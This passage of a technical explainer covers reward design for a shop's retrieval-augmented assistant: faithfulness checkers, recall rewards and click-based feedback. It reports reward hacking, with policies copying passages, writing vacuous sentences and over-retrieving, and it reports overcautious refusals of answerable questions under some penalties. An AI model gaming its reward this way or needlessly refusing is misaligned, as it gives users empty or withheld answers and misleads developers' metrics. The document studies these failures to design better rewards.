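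Some answers, such as a greeting or a request for the order number, contain no claims. The formula then gives 0/0, and the Ragas paper doesn't define a value for that case. The same problem can occur when the first prompt extracts no claims from an ordinary answer. The GitHub user 13416157913 (2024), in *Hello,calculate faithfulness Error*, reported an error message that the Ragas software had generated no statements from a Chinese sample. An engineer can leave such a case off a dashboard, but a training program needs a score for it. A score of 1 would let the policy earn full marks with a greeting, while a score of 0 would rate a sensible request for the order number as low as an invented answer.

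Refusals raise a similar problem. "Our documents don't say whether the warranty covers water damage" can count as a claim about the documents or as no claim, depending on the prompt. Langfuse advises against counting statements of inability as claims, so that honest refusals don't lose points. But this equally protects refusals made when the passages did contain the answer, because the score doesn't measure whether they did.

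*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by asking each question twice, once with passages that contained the answer and once with the key information removed. Most of the 39 models answered too readily. Qwen3.6-27B in its reasoning mode answered 57% of the questions whose passages were insufficient and refused 2% of those it could have answered. Olmo-3-7B refused too readily, answering 12% of the first group and refusing 48% of the second. Training on more examples of refusal reduced unsupported answers but increased needless refusals.

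### Agreement with human labels

In the original test, Ragas chose the more faithful of two answers in 95% of cases. The same language model managed only 72% when asked to grade answers from 0 to 10, so checking separate statements helps. But the test used the easy benchmark of 50 Wikipedia pages on which Li and colleagues later tested their small judge. The benchmark's results also depend on how researchers count ties. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes ties in which two answers have the same faithfulness score even though people consider one better. Researchers can count these as a success, half a success or a failure. Ties are likely because an answer with four statements can only score 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. In training, a tie means that the better answer earns no extra reward for faithfulness.

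More recent tests compare scores or single verdicts. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts and Ragas, using GPT-5.1 as its language model, scored the same 50 answers. The experts' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and at somewhat above 0.77 with the Ragas scores. Ragas gave slightly higher scores, averaging 0.76 against the experts' 0.75 and 0.70. This agreement is good enough to compare two systems over many questions, but it leaves a good deal of error in the score of a single answer, and training uses the scores of single answers.

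*ragR* (2026), which presents a version of Ragas for the programming language R, reports 90% to 93% agreement with human annotators on individual statements. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30 in the three experiments. Almost all the statements were supported, so Ragas and the annotators could agree often even though they seldom flagged the same statements as unsupported. If 95 of 100 statements are supported, a checker that always answers Yes agrees with people 95% of the time, but it finds none of the five unsupported statements and has a kappa of 0.

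This matters more for training than for evaluation. Once most of a policy's claims have support, differences in reward between its answers come from the few claims the checker rejects, and the checker is least reliable on those.

People don't automatically agree on faithfulness either. In a pilot for *MEMERAG* (2025), three annotators labelled each sentence of ten English answers, choosing among several kinds of error. They agreed so poorly that the researchers cut the number of error types, but chance-corrected agreement was still only 0.45. It rose to 0.81 after the researchers analysed the disagreements and wrote a step-by-step procedure. Developers who check a faithfulness score against human labels therefore first have to decide what counts as supported, including whether a conclusion like the nine remaining days does.

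### Support checkers

Ragas makes two language-model calls per answer, so a training run with 153,600 answers, like the one in the previous section, would require 307,200 calls. Developers therefore often use a support checker, a smaller model trained to decide whether a text supports a statement. Ragas offers Vectara's free classifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, for its second step, but the first step still requires a language model to write the statements.

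Other checkers skip the first step and score each sentence of the answer as it stands. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B reads a passage and a sentence and returns the probability that the passage supports the sentence. A program typically counts the sentence as supported if the probability is at least 0.5. The share of supported sentences is close to the Ragas score but not identical. For example, if a sentence correctly offers store credit but wrongly promises free return shipping, Ragas would split it into two claims and give it a score of 0.5, whereas a sentence checker would count the whole sentence as either supported or unsupported. If the passages are long, the program may cut them into chunks, check the sentence against each one and keep the highest probability. A true sentence that combines facts from two chunks can then count as unsupported.

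Small checkers make more mistakes than large models, though the difference can be modest. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with human labels. They averaged each model's accuracy on supported sentences with its accuracy on unsupported ones, so a model that always answered Yes would score 0.50. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 0.75, and the larger Gemma-4-31B scored 0.81.

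Developers can also train a checker for their own task. *Beyond Correctness* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label 27,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of them. The trained model's verdicts matched Claude's on about 90% of the remaining 3,000. One of the researchers then labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with the trained model on 91 and with Claude on 85. This suggests that the cheaper model was an adequate replacement for Claude, though 100 examples are too few to show that it was more accurate.

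### Why copying pays

A sentence that repeats a passage word for word is supported almost by definition. Pham and colleagues worked out how this affects a reward equal to the share of supported sentences. They count a sentence as copied if at least half its words are in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as authored otherwise.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, s_a the share of authored sentences that it accepts, and ρ = n_c/n the share of sentences that are copied. The number of accepted sentences is n_c·s_c + n_a·s_a. Dividing by n gives

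R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a

and rearranging gives

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The reward is linear in ρ. Whenever the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model wrote itself, replacing one of the model's sentences with a copied one raises the reward, even if the model's own writing becomes no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues measured the two rates before training. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. At these rates, an answer would score 0.847 with no copying, about 0.90 if half its sentences were copied and 0.958 if all were. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, the rejection rates were 23.9% and 3.0%, so copying would raise the score almost twice as much.

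Two other checkers found the same difference almost everywhere. In human labels for 131,087 sentences from another collection, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Copying is safer, and such a reward may be fine for applications that need verbatim quotations. But an accurate copy shows only that the source supports itself, not that the model can explain the source correctly, apply it to a customer's case or choose the right part.

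The checker also accepts close paraphrase more often than looser wording. When the researchers sorted authored sentences by their similarity to the nearest sentence in the passages, the checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers increased copying for every model and every set of questions, so best-of-n selection has the same problem even without training on the score.

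### What training on the score produced

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximise the share of supported sentences. The table shows the results on ASQA. All values except length are percentages. "Copied" is the share of an answer's words in verbatim runs of at least five words. Exact match is the share of the reference's short answers that appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Length in words | Copied | Refusals | Empty sentences |
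|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO + KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO + KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and lost over a third of their correct facts. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no authored sentences. Shortening an answer raises the reward for the same reason that dropping the nine days from Answer A does.

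Llama-3.1-8B also reached a high reward, but in a different way. After training, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Responses like these received a reward of 99.8 and an exact match of 0.5. Only 4.6% of the words were copied, so a developer who checked only for copying would have missed the problem. Pham and colleagues call such sentences vacuous and test for them by giving the checker the question instead of the passages to see whether the question alone supports the claim. For example, a question about who wrote a song already supports the claim that the song exists.

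The KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, kept copying at its original level. But answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. On two sets of questions that the researchers had kept out of training, refusals by this model rose from 4% and 7% to 46% and 44%. A formula shows why the penalty can't remove the incentive. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β is

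π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y. With β = 0.04, as in these runs, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^2.5, or about 12. A larger β would reduce the factor, but it would equally reduce any improvement for which the developers were training.

The direct remedy is to subtract points for copying. Pham and colleagues set the penalty to the measured difference between s_c and s_a, 0.071 for this model, so that a copied sentence would on average score no higher than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. The checker evidently accepted most of these refusals, since the reward still rose to 92.0. On ELI5 the refusal rate reached 95%. Across all the models and question sets, almost half of the refusals under this penalty were of questions that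 the passages at least partly answered.

DPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers instead of sampling new ones, also led to copying. When the researchers repeated the test with pairs whose two answers copied almost equally, the share of copied words still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Before training, Pham and colleagues computed which sentences GRPO would make more likely. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, it would reinforce 75.5% of those that were authored, informative and supported, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

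### Credit for single sentences

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores sentences instead of answers. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the question alone supports it or if the passages don't. Otherwise its credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

A probability of 0.5 earns a credit of 0, 0.75 earns about 0.58 and 1 earns 1. From each sentence's credit, the algorithm then subtracts the mean for all sentences in the group, whichever answers they come from, and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole answers. A sentence that earns no credit always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any sentence earns credit.

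Of the three support answers, Answer A has four sentences, three of which earn credit. Answer B has three copied sentences, which earn none. Answer C has two sentences, and earns credit for the one saying that the customer is within the 30 days but not for the one promising the refund. If each credited sentence earns 1 and each of the others 0, the nine scores have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.50. Each credited sentence then gets an advantage of +1.12 and each of the others −0.89. Training now makes Answer A's three supported sentences more likely and all of Answer B less likely. It also makes the false promise in Answer C less likely without penalizing the other sentence. But the correct sentence about the nine days also gets −0.89, because the method relies on the same checker.

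Pham and colleagues trained four models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions. They counted an error only when Gemma-4-31B, which had played no part in training, rejected an authored sentence outright. The error rate fell in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38%, while the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. The second figure is needed because a model can also reduce its error rate by saying less. For Qwen3.5-9B, the copy penalty produced the lowest error rate but only 1.2 supported authored sentences per answer, compared with 2.2 before training and 3.0 with sentence credit. Exact match on ASQA fell only slightly with sentence credit, from 45.5 to 44.9.

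Human annotators confirmed the improvement on a smaller scale. For each of 250 questions, they examined one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the trained version. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the trained model's. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, they preferred the trained model 22 times and the untrained one 12 times, and the other 41 were ties. The two LLM judges showed no overall preference, giving the trained models average win rates of 51.0% and 49.1% against the untrained ones.

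Scoring by sentence was not enough without both content tests. Without the test for copying, the share of copied words in Qwen3.5-9B's answers rose from 22% to 33%, above its level before training. Without the test for vacuous sentences, the error rate on one held-out set of expert questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Training with this method leads models to answer some questions they should refuse. Qwen3.5-9B refused 4.9% of questions before training and 0.2% afterwards, because a refusal earns no credit when the checker finds it unsupported or vacuous. The untrained models had mostly refused for good reason. In 181 cases where an untrained model rightly refused and the trained one answered, the trained model won only 32.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. A shop using this method would have to reward justified refusals separately. The copying test compares exact wording, so a model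 could get around it with close paraphrases, although in 17 of the 20 combinations the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than before. Each competing method had only one training run per model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Faithfulness beside a correctness check

In the experiments on copying, the reward depended only on faithfulness. Other researchers have combined faithfulness with a check of the final answer and got better results.

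VERITAS, the training method in *Beyond Correctness*, applies to models that alternate between reasoning and searching. Its reward gives a weight of 1 to an exact match with the reference answer, 0.05 to whether the reasoning after each search uses what the search returned, and 0.02 to whether the final answer appears in the reasoning before it. The last two add at most 0.07, so a wrong answer with perfectly faithful reasoning cannot outscore a right one.

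Training with the exact match and the 0.05 component gave an average accuracy of 44.7% on seven question sets, compared with 43.1% for the same training without faithfulness rewards. The faithfulness of the reasoning to the search results rose from 61% to 70%. The accuracy gain is small but probably not due to chance, since three further runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%.

These results depended on introducing the faithfulness reward gradually and giving it a small weight. The researchers used only the correctness reward for the first pass through the training data, then phased in the other components over half a pass. When they applied the faithfulness reward from the start, faithfulness reached 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, though accuracy was no lower than without any faithfulness reward; the model had lost only the accuracy gain that came with phasing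 the reward in. Weights above 0.05 also reduced accuracy. Rewarding an unrelated quality could do more damage. In an earlier version of the model, a reward for correct formatting left accuracy about the same but cut faithfulness from 61% to 36%, because the model often went straight to its next search without discussing what it had found.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, gave faithfulness a much larger share of the reward. Their method, CRAFT, trains a model to write a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and a short answer. The reward has four components, each with a weight of 1: correct format, the right documents, an exact match with the reference answer and an LLM judge's faithfulness score. The judge checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, stays within the listed documents, leads to the answer and makes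 only claims that the documents support. Only the last check resembles the Ragas score.

A model with 7 billion parameters improved on all three sets of questions that require combining several documents. On the hardest, MuSiQue, exact match rose from 35.8% to 53.1% and faithfulness from 58.5% to 83.9%. Most of this gain came from the other three components, which reached 51.5% and 82.0% without the judge. Averaged over all the comparisons, the judge added 1.75 points of accuracy and 1.89 of faithfulness, and increased training time by 23%. The same judge model also measured the final faithfulness, so part of the judge's contribution may reflect that model's biases, although it agreed with human annotators on 93% of the checks in a sample of 500 answers.

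Faithfulness and correctness can diverge widely, as they did in the smallest CRAFT models. With a simpler template, a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 91% on faithfulness on MuSiQue but had no exact matches. With another template, a 3-billion-parameter model's exact match rose from 17% to 32% while its faithfulness fell from 39% to under 1%. The faithfulness score also depends on how the judge's checks are combined. With the full template, the smallest model averaged 0.88 on the separate checks at the end of training, but the judge's overall verdict was a pass for only about 1% of its test answers.

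VERITAS and CRAFT rely on short reference answers that a program can match. The shop has none for most of its customers' questions, and its formula gives faithfulness a weight of 0.25 without also checking correctness. For long answers, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen et al., 2026) adds terms for detail and relevance, because a reward for accuracy alone favours short answers. A term for detail would discourage the policy from deleting the sentence about the nine days, but not from copying. A long extract from the shop's rules is both detailed and faithful, so only the relevance term would count against Answer B.

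## Retrieval recall

An answer can be faithful to its passages and still fail the customer if the passages lack what he needs. Retrieval recall measures how much of the needed material the search found. It has a weight of 0.15 in the shop's formula, and all three answers to the headphone question score 0.9 on it.

### Documents and claims

Developers compute recall in two main ways. Document recall uses a list of documents that people have labelled as relevant to the question:

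document recall = relevant documents retrieved / all relevant documents

Context recall uses a reference answer instead. A language model splits the reference into claims and decides whether the retrieved passages support each one:

context recall = reference claims that the passages support / all reference claims

Ragas' *Context Recall* gives both formulas and recommends using the reference answer in place of labelled passages, which take a long time to prepare. The second formula resembles the one for faithfulness, but its claims come from the reference answer, so the policy's answer doesn't affect it.

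Document recall and context recall can differ. Suppose the shop's staff have written a ten-claim reference answer to the headphone question and labelled two pages as relevant: the returns policy and a help page that repeats the policy's rule on opened goods. The retriever finds only the returns policy, so document recall is 1/2 = 0.5. That page supports nine of the ten claims, so context recall is 0.9. The tenth claim, that the customer has nine days left, is not on any page. Fetching the help page too would raise document recall to 1.0 but leave context recall at 0.9.

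A program that compares page numbers can also make the opposite error, counting a page as found when the retrieved text supports none of the claims. This happens if the retriever cuts pages into chunks and retrieves only the chunk of the returns policy about damaged parcels.

Context recall also depends on the model that checks the claims. In an example from the Ragas documentation, the reference is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and the only retrieved passage is "Paris is the capital of France." The score is 1.0, although the passage doesn't mention the tower. On the same page, this passage scores 0.5 in an example of document recall that has two passages labelled as relevant.

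Researchers who work with short answers often use answer match, a test that takes less work. It gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and 0 otherwise. For the headphone question, "30 days" could match an irrelevant page about warranty claims.

### Live traffic has no references

All of these scores require a record of what the search should have found. Researchers can build training questions around such records, as Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They linked facts from the database Wikidata into 14,000 questions and stored the Wikipedia passages that support each fact. New questions from customers, however, come with no labelled pages or reference answers.

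For such questions the shop can leave recall out or use a substitute. Databricks' *RAGAS scorers* lists context relevance, which rates how relevant the retrieved text is to the question, and context utilization, which rates how effectively the answer uses that text. An older version of Ragas' *Context Recall* describes context utilization as the reference-free version of the metric. A relevance score can show that the passages are unrelated to the question, but it can't reliably show that a page with an important exception is missing.

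Using the policy's own answer as the reference turns context recall into a second faithfulness score. In the shop's composite, faithfulness would then have a total weight of 0.40. Answer A would fall from 0.6175 to 0.595 and the copied Answer B would rise from 0.65 to 0.665, so B's lead would more than double.

### Which action earns the credit

Recall depends on what the retriever returns. If the retriever is fixed and receives the customer's question directly, every rollout for that question gets the same passages and the same recall. GRPO then subtracts the recall term along with the rest of the group's mean. In the headphone example, the term adds 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 to each reward:

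| | Reward with recall | Reward without recall | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.6175 | 0.4825 | −0.0200 | −1.40 |
| Answer B | 0.6500 | 0.5150 | +0.0125 | +0.87 |
| Answer C | 0.6450 | 0.5100 | +0.0075 | +0.52 |

The last two columns are the same with or without recall, and they would stay the same if recall were 0.1 or its weight were 5. Recall therefore has no effect in this training run. It can't affect best-of-n selection either, since all n answers share the same passages. It is still worth tracking on a dashboard, where engineers can use it to see whether the retriever needs work.

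Recall becomes useful in training when the policy writes the search queries. Suppose Answer C came from a rollout that searched only for "refund time limit" and reached a recall of 0.3. Its reward would drop by 0.09 to 0.555, below Answer A's. Training would then favour the better query. But GRPO reinforces the whole rollout, so an excellent search can also make a false answer in the same rollout more likely.

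Huang and colleagues tested whether it helps to give the credit only to the search that earned it. One of their questions is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. Answering it requires three facts: the monarch's identity, his father's identity and the father's dynasty. In one rollout, a search found the first and third, for a coverage of 2/3. A search earns credit only for raising coverage above its previous maximum, so repeating a successful search earns nothing. The algorithm compares this credit with the other rollouts' credit at the same search step and adds the result to the advantage of the query's tokens. The final answer's tokens keep an advantage based only on the answer.

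The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model and measured F1, the word overlap between its answers and the references, on seven question sets. Rewarding only the final answer gave an average F1 of 51.25. Adding coverage to the total reward gave 52.64, and crediting it to the search gave 54.34. When the researchers shuffled the credits among the rollouts, so that many went to the wrong query, the average was 52.22. About two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on rewarding the right search.

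Restricting this credit to groups whose answers did not all score the same gave 54.02, compared with 52.07 when it was restricted to groups whose answers did. The second result was lower even though the answer reward provides no advantage in groups with identical scores. Both restrictions also reduced the total amount of credit.

### Raising recall without helping the user

Recall never falls when a policy retrieves additional passages, because they can increase the number of relevant documents or supported claims but not the total that number is divided by. Retrieving the whole collection gives the maximum document recall. A policy can therefore raise recall by searching more often, requesting more passages per search or writing broader queries. If the reward measures the evidence that the model quotes, the model can also raise it by quoting everything. The shop's assistant could search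 for returns, refunds, warranties and deliveries for every question, which would make the customer wait longer without improving the answer.

Retrieving more passages may make the answer worse, because irrelevant passages distract the model. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to send several queries at each step. Accuracy peaked at three queries per step and three passages per query, and fell when either number was higher.

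Some systems nonetheless reward quantity directly. A table in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists a bonus for extra search calls and another that adds γᵏ⁻¹ for the k-th retry, as long as the output has the right format. With γ below 1, the bonus shrinks with each retry but never reaches zero. Liu and colleagues are more careful. They add a bonus of 0.1 only when a rollout averages more than two queries per step and its answer shares at least one word with the reference.

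Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, observed over-retrieval during training. Their agent searches a collection and then selects up to 30 documents for another model to use. Its reward has separate terms for recall among all the documents it encounters and for the quality of the final selection. In one run, the agent soon began running many searches at once. It encountered more of the relevant documents, but recall in its final selection stalled at about 0.53. In a second run, a bonus for using a variety of tools kept the agent reviewing and checking documents as well, and recall in the final selection reached about 0.60.

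Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, rewarded a search agent only for matching the correct answer. The share of correct final answers peaked after about 50 steps and then fell abruptly, while recall kept rising.

Rewarding searches does not always lead to over-retrieval. Huang and colleagues trained an agent with credit for individual searches, and it averaged 2.55 searches per question, only slightly more than the 2.45 of the agent trained on answers alone. The first agent's reward also included answer quality, and searches that found nothing new earned no credit.

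### RecaLLM's reward and density penalty

*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) rewards a different kind of recall. The passages are already in the prompt, and the model copies the parts it needs into its reasoning before using them. While the model is copying, the software restricts it to text that appears word for word in the prompt or in its own earlier output. A program can therefore locate each copied span and compare it with the passages labelled as relevant. The model chooses what to copy, so this score differs between rollouts even when the passages are the same. It can therefore affect a GRPO advantage in cases where ordinary recall can't.

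The composite reward is

R = 0.2 × format + 0.4 × (answer + retrieval)/2 + 0.4 × (√((answer + 0.01)(retrieval + 0.01)) − 0.01)

The last term is close to the geometric mean of the two scores, which is high only when both are high. A correctly formatted rollout with 0.5 on both scores gets 0.60. One with a perfect retrieval score and a worthless answer gets 0.44, as does one with the scores reversed. If the last term were a plain average, all three would get 0.60.

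Whitecross and Rahimi cap the credit for each passage to discourage the model from copying all of it. They measure overlap as twice the number of shared characters divided by the combined length of the span and the passage. For most question answering, an overlap of 0.4 earns full credit. Copying 100 characters of a 400-character passage gives 200/500 = 0.4, so copying the rest earns nothing more.

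The cap doesn't stop the model from copying a little of everything. Only the best span for each relevant passage counts, so spans from irrelevant passages cost nothing. The density penalty addresses this by multiplying the retrieval score by

(1/2)^(max(0, d − 4)/4), where d = (copied spans − free spans) / (tokens written / 1,024)

For questions that combine several passages, the allowance is four spans, so a response of 1,024 tokens can contain eight without a penalty. At that length, twelve spans halve the retrieval score, and 24 reduce it to a sixteenth. The penalty depends on density, so a model can also reduce it by writing more. With 24 spans in 2,048 tokens, it keeps about 35% of the score. A further penalty applies to spans of fewer than five characters and to unpaired copy markers.

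Early in training, the number of copied spans per response fell from 20–40 to 5–7, while their overlap with the relevant passages rose. The penalty was meant to produce this behaviour, but Whitecross and Rahimi didn't test the reward with only the penalty removed, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

Removing the whole retrieval score, including the penalties, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten kinds of task from 71.3 to 65.5. Its score for ranking passages by relevance fell from 38.8 to 28.0. On questions about a single long document, the model did better without the retrieval score, 76.0 against 72.2. Those documents had no labelled passages, so copying any span had earned full overlap credit.

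### Rewarding retrieval or only the answer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, reward evidence according to whether another model can use it. After searching, the policy writes out the relevant evidence and then its answer. A small model from a different family, which doesn't change during training, receives only the question and the evidence and writes its own answer. The reward is

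R = F1 of the policy's answer + F1 of the other model's answer + format reward

This method needs a reference answer but no labelled passages. But the formula doesn't check that the evidence came from the search, so a policy could write an answer learned in earlier training into the evidence and get the full evidence score without finding anything.

Removing the evidence step and its reward lowered F1 on all seven question sets, for both a smaller and a larger model. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of writing down the evidence. Zhao and colleagues also compared R-Search with Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer. R-Search's average of exact match and F1 was 1.3 points higher with 7 billion parameters (53.6 against 52.3) and 0.3 points higher with 3 billion (47.6 against 47.3).

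Wang and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with Search-R1 didn't search at all, repeated a query or sent an invalid one in 23% of its rollouts. Their remedy, DeSA, rewards recall first, then switches to rewarding only the final answer just before accuracy starts to fall. This cut the share of faulty rollouts to 7% and gave better answers than rewarding both at once with weights of 0.5 each. Recall continued to rise in the second stage, from 62.6% to 64.5%, although the reward no longer included it.

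The table shows average scores on the same seven question sets. The F1 values for R-Search are plain averages of the seven published scores.

| Experiment | Parameters | Measure | Without retrieval reward | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, evidence reward | 3 billion | F1 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, evidence reward | 7 billion | F1 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, recall and answer together | 3 billion | Exact match | 33.6 | 35.0 |
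| Wang and colleagues, recall first, then answer | 3 billion | Exact match | 33.6 | 36.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, coverage added to the total | 4 billion | F1 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, coverage credited to the search | 4 billion | F1 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, bonuses for several queries and for extracting the answer | 3 billion | Exact match | 39.7 | 41.6 |

The gains are consistent but small, at 1 to 3 points. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found little benefit from a retrieval reward, whatever its weight. The paper suggests that the answer reward already teaches a model to write good queries, because good queries lead to correct answers. The retrieval reward it tested was based on answer match, which may also have pushed the model towards passages that merely contained the right words.

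*InfoAgent* (2025) gave rollouts with wrong answers a bonus based on the share of the needed entities they had found. The bonus was capped so that only a correct answer could earn the top score. The average reward was about 0.2 higher with the bonus, but this shows only that many failed rollouts had found some of the entities.

All seven question sets in the table have short answers that a program can check. It is unclear whether a retrieval reward helps as much with long answers, such as an explanation of a returns policy.

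### Finding evidence and using it

Answer B ignores the rule on opened goods and Answer C contradicts it, yet both get the same 0.9 for recall as Answer A.

A model can lose evidence when it selects documents. On one benchmark used by Jiang and colleagues, the open model GPT-OSS-20B encountered 82% of the relevant documents during its searches but kept only 25% in its final selection. A model can also fail to use evidence in the passages it retrieves. With DeSA, the retrieved text contained the reference answer for 64.5% of all test questions, but the model answered only 40.3% correctly. For at least 24% of the questions, the answer was in the text but the model's response didn't match it. Some of those responses were probably correct but worded differently, and some of the matches in the text were probably coincidental.

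Whitecross and Rahimi demonstrated the problem by putting a whole table of numbered entries in the prompt, so recall was perfect. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for an entry directly, it gave the correct value 80.6% of the time. In another version, the model had to solve a math problem to find out which entry to look up. Even when the researchers interrupted its reasoning and supplied the correct entry number and the beginning of the table row, it completed the row correctly only 40.7% of the time.

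Retrieval rewards don't necessarily improve how well a model uses its evidence. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, crediting each search raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%, but at the same coverage, the model's answers were not consistently better than those of the model trained on answers alone. To test whether a model uses its evidence, developers have to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. If the assistant still offers store credit after the shop has removed every passage that mentions it, the offer didn't come from the passages.

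## Thumbs-up and other user feedback

The predicted thumbs-up is the only component of the shop's reward based on feedback from customers. It can therefore reflect problems that the judge, faithfulness checker and recall formula miss, such as a correct answer that customers don't understand. It also raises the score of the false Answer C more than any other component does, because customers like to hear that they will get their money back.

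### From clicks to a score

User reactions can't serve directly as rewards for most rollouts, because GRPO needs scores for a whole group of answers to each question and the customer sees only one. Few people who read an answer react to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot gave about 0.1% of its messages a Love reaction, a heart emoji. Developers therefore train a model on past answers to predict users' reactions, and use its predictions to score new answers.

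Like the reward models described earlier, such a click model reads the conversation and the answer and returns a single number, u. Its training minimises

loss = −[s · log σ(u) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u))]

where s is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and σ(u) is the predicted probability of a click. Instead of pairs of answers to the same question, a click model learns from single answers to different questions, so it can't easily separate the effect of the answer from that of the question or the user's mood. To measure this disadvantage, Han and colleagues took a public set of answer pairs and discarded one answer from each. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate at recognising preferred answers than one trained on full pairs.

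*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not react, so a missing click is not a reliable sign of a bad answer. Some kinds of answers also draw more reactions than others. People often copy a useful factual answer into a document but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed.

### How unrepresentative clickers distort the score

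Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shop gives Answer A to 1,000 customers with opened headphones and Answer C to another 1,000. If the shop asked everyone, 800 would approve of Answer A but only 600 of Answer C, because many would notice that Answer C ignores the opened box. But the shop sees only the clicks. Answer A is correct but disappointing, so few customers click thumbs-up, and some who wanted a refund click thumbs-down in anger. Customers delighted by Answer C click thumbs-up more readily, while those who distrust it mostly leave the chat and phone the shop instead of clicking.

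| | Answer A (correct) | Answer C (pleasing, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who would approve if asked | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Share of these who click thumbs-up | 1% | 3% |
| Share of the others who click thumbs-down | 4% | 0.5% |
| Thumbs-up clicks | 8 | 18 |
| Thumbs-down clicks | 8 | 2 |
| **Thumbs-up as a share of clicks** | **0.50** | **0.90** |

A model trained on these clicks would learn to predict 0.50 for Answer A and 0.90 for Answer C, the values in the shop's formula. With the true approval rates of 0.80 and 0.60, Answer A's reward would rise from 0.6175 to 0.6625 and Answer C's would fall from 0.645 to 0.60. Collecting a hundred times as many clicks wouldn't help, since the model would only learn the wrong values more precisely. Counting silent customers as zeros, as Meta did, wouldn't help either, because Answer C would still score higher, at 0.018 to Answer A's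 0.008.

When some topics attract more clicks than others, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes weighting each topic's approval rate by the topic's share of all conversations instead of its share of clicks. If refunds made up 10% of conversations but half of all clicks, and approval was 40% for refunds and 90% for everything else, the plain average would be 65% and the corrected one 85%. This gives the shop a better estimate of overall satisfaction, but the basic method assumes that, within a topic, whether users click doesn't depend on how satisfied they are. Answers A and C belong to the same topic, so reweighting topics wouldn't change their order.

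### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Han and colleagues chose the Love reaction because, of three signals, it best predicted whether new users would return. When the share of messages a user loved on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, since people who already like a chatbot may both send more Love reactions and come back more often.

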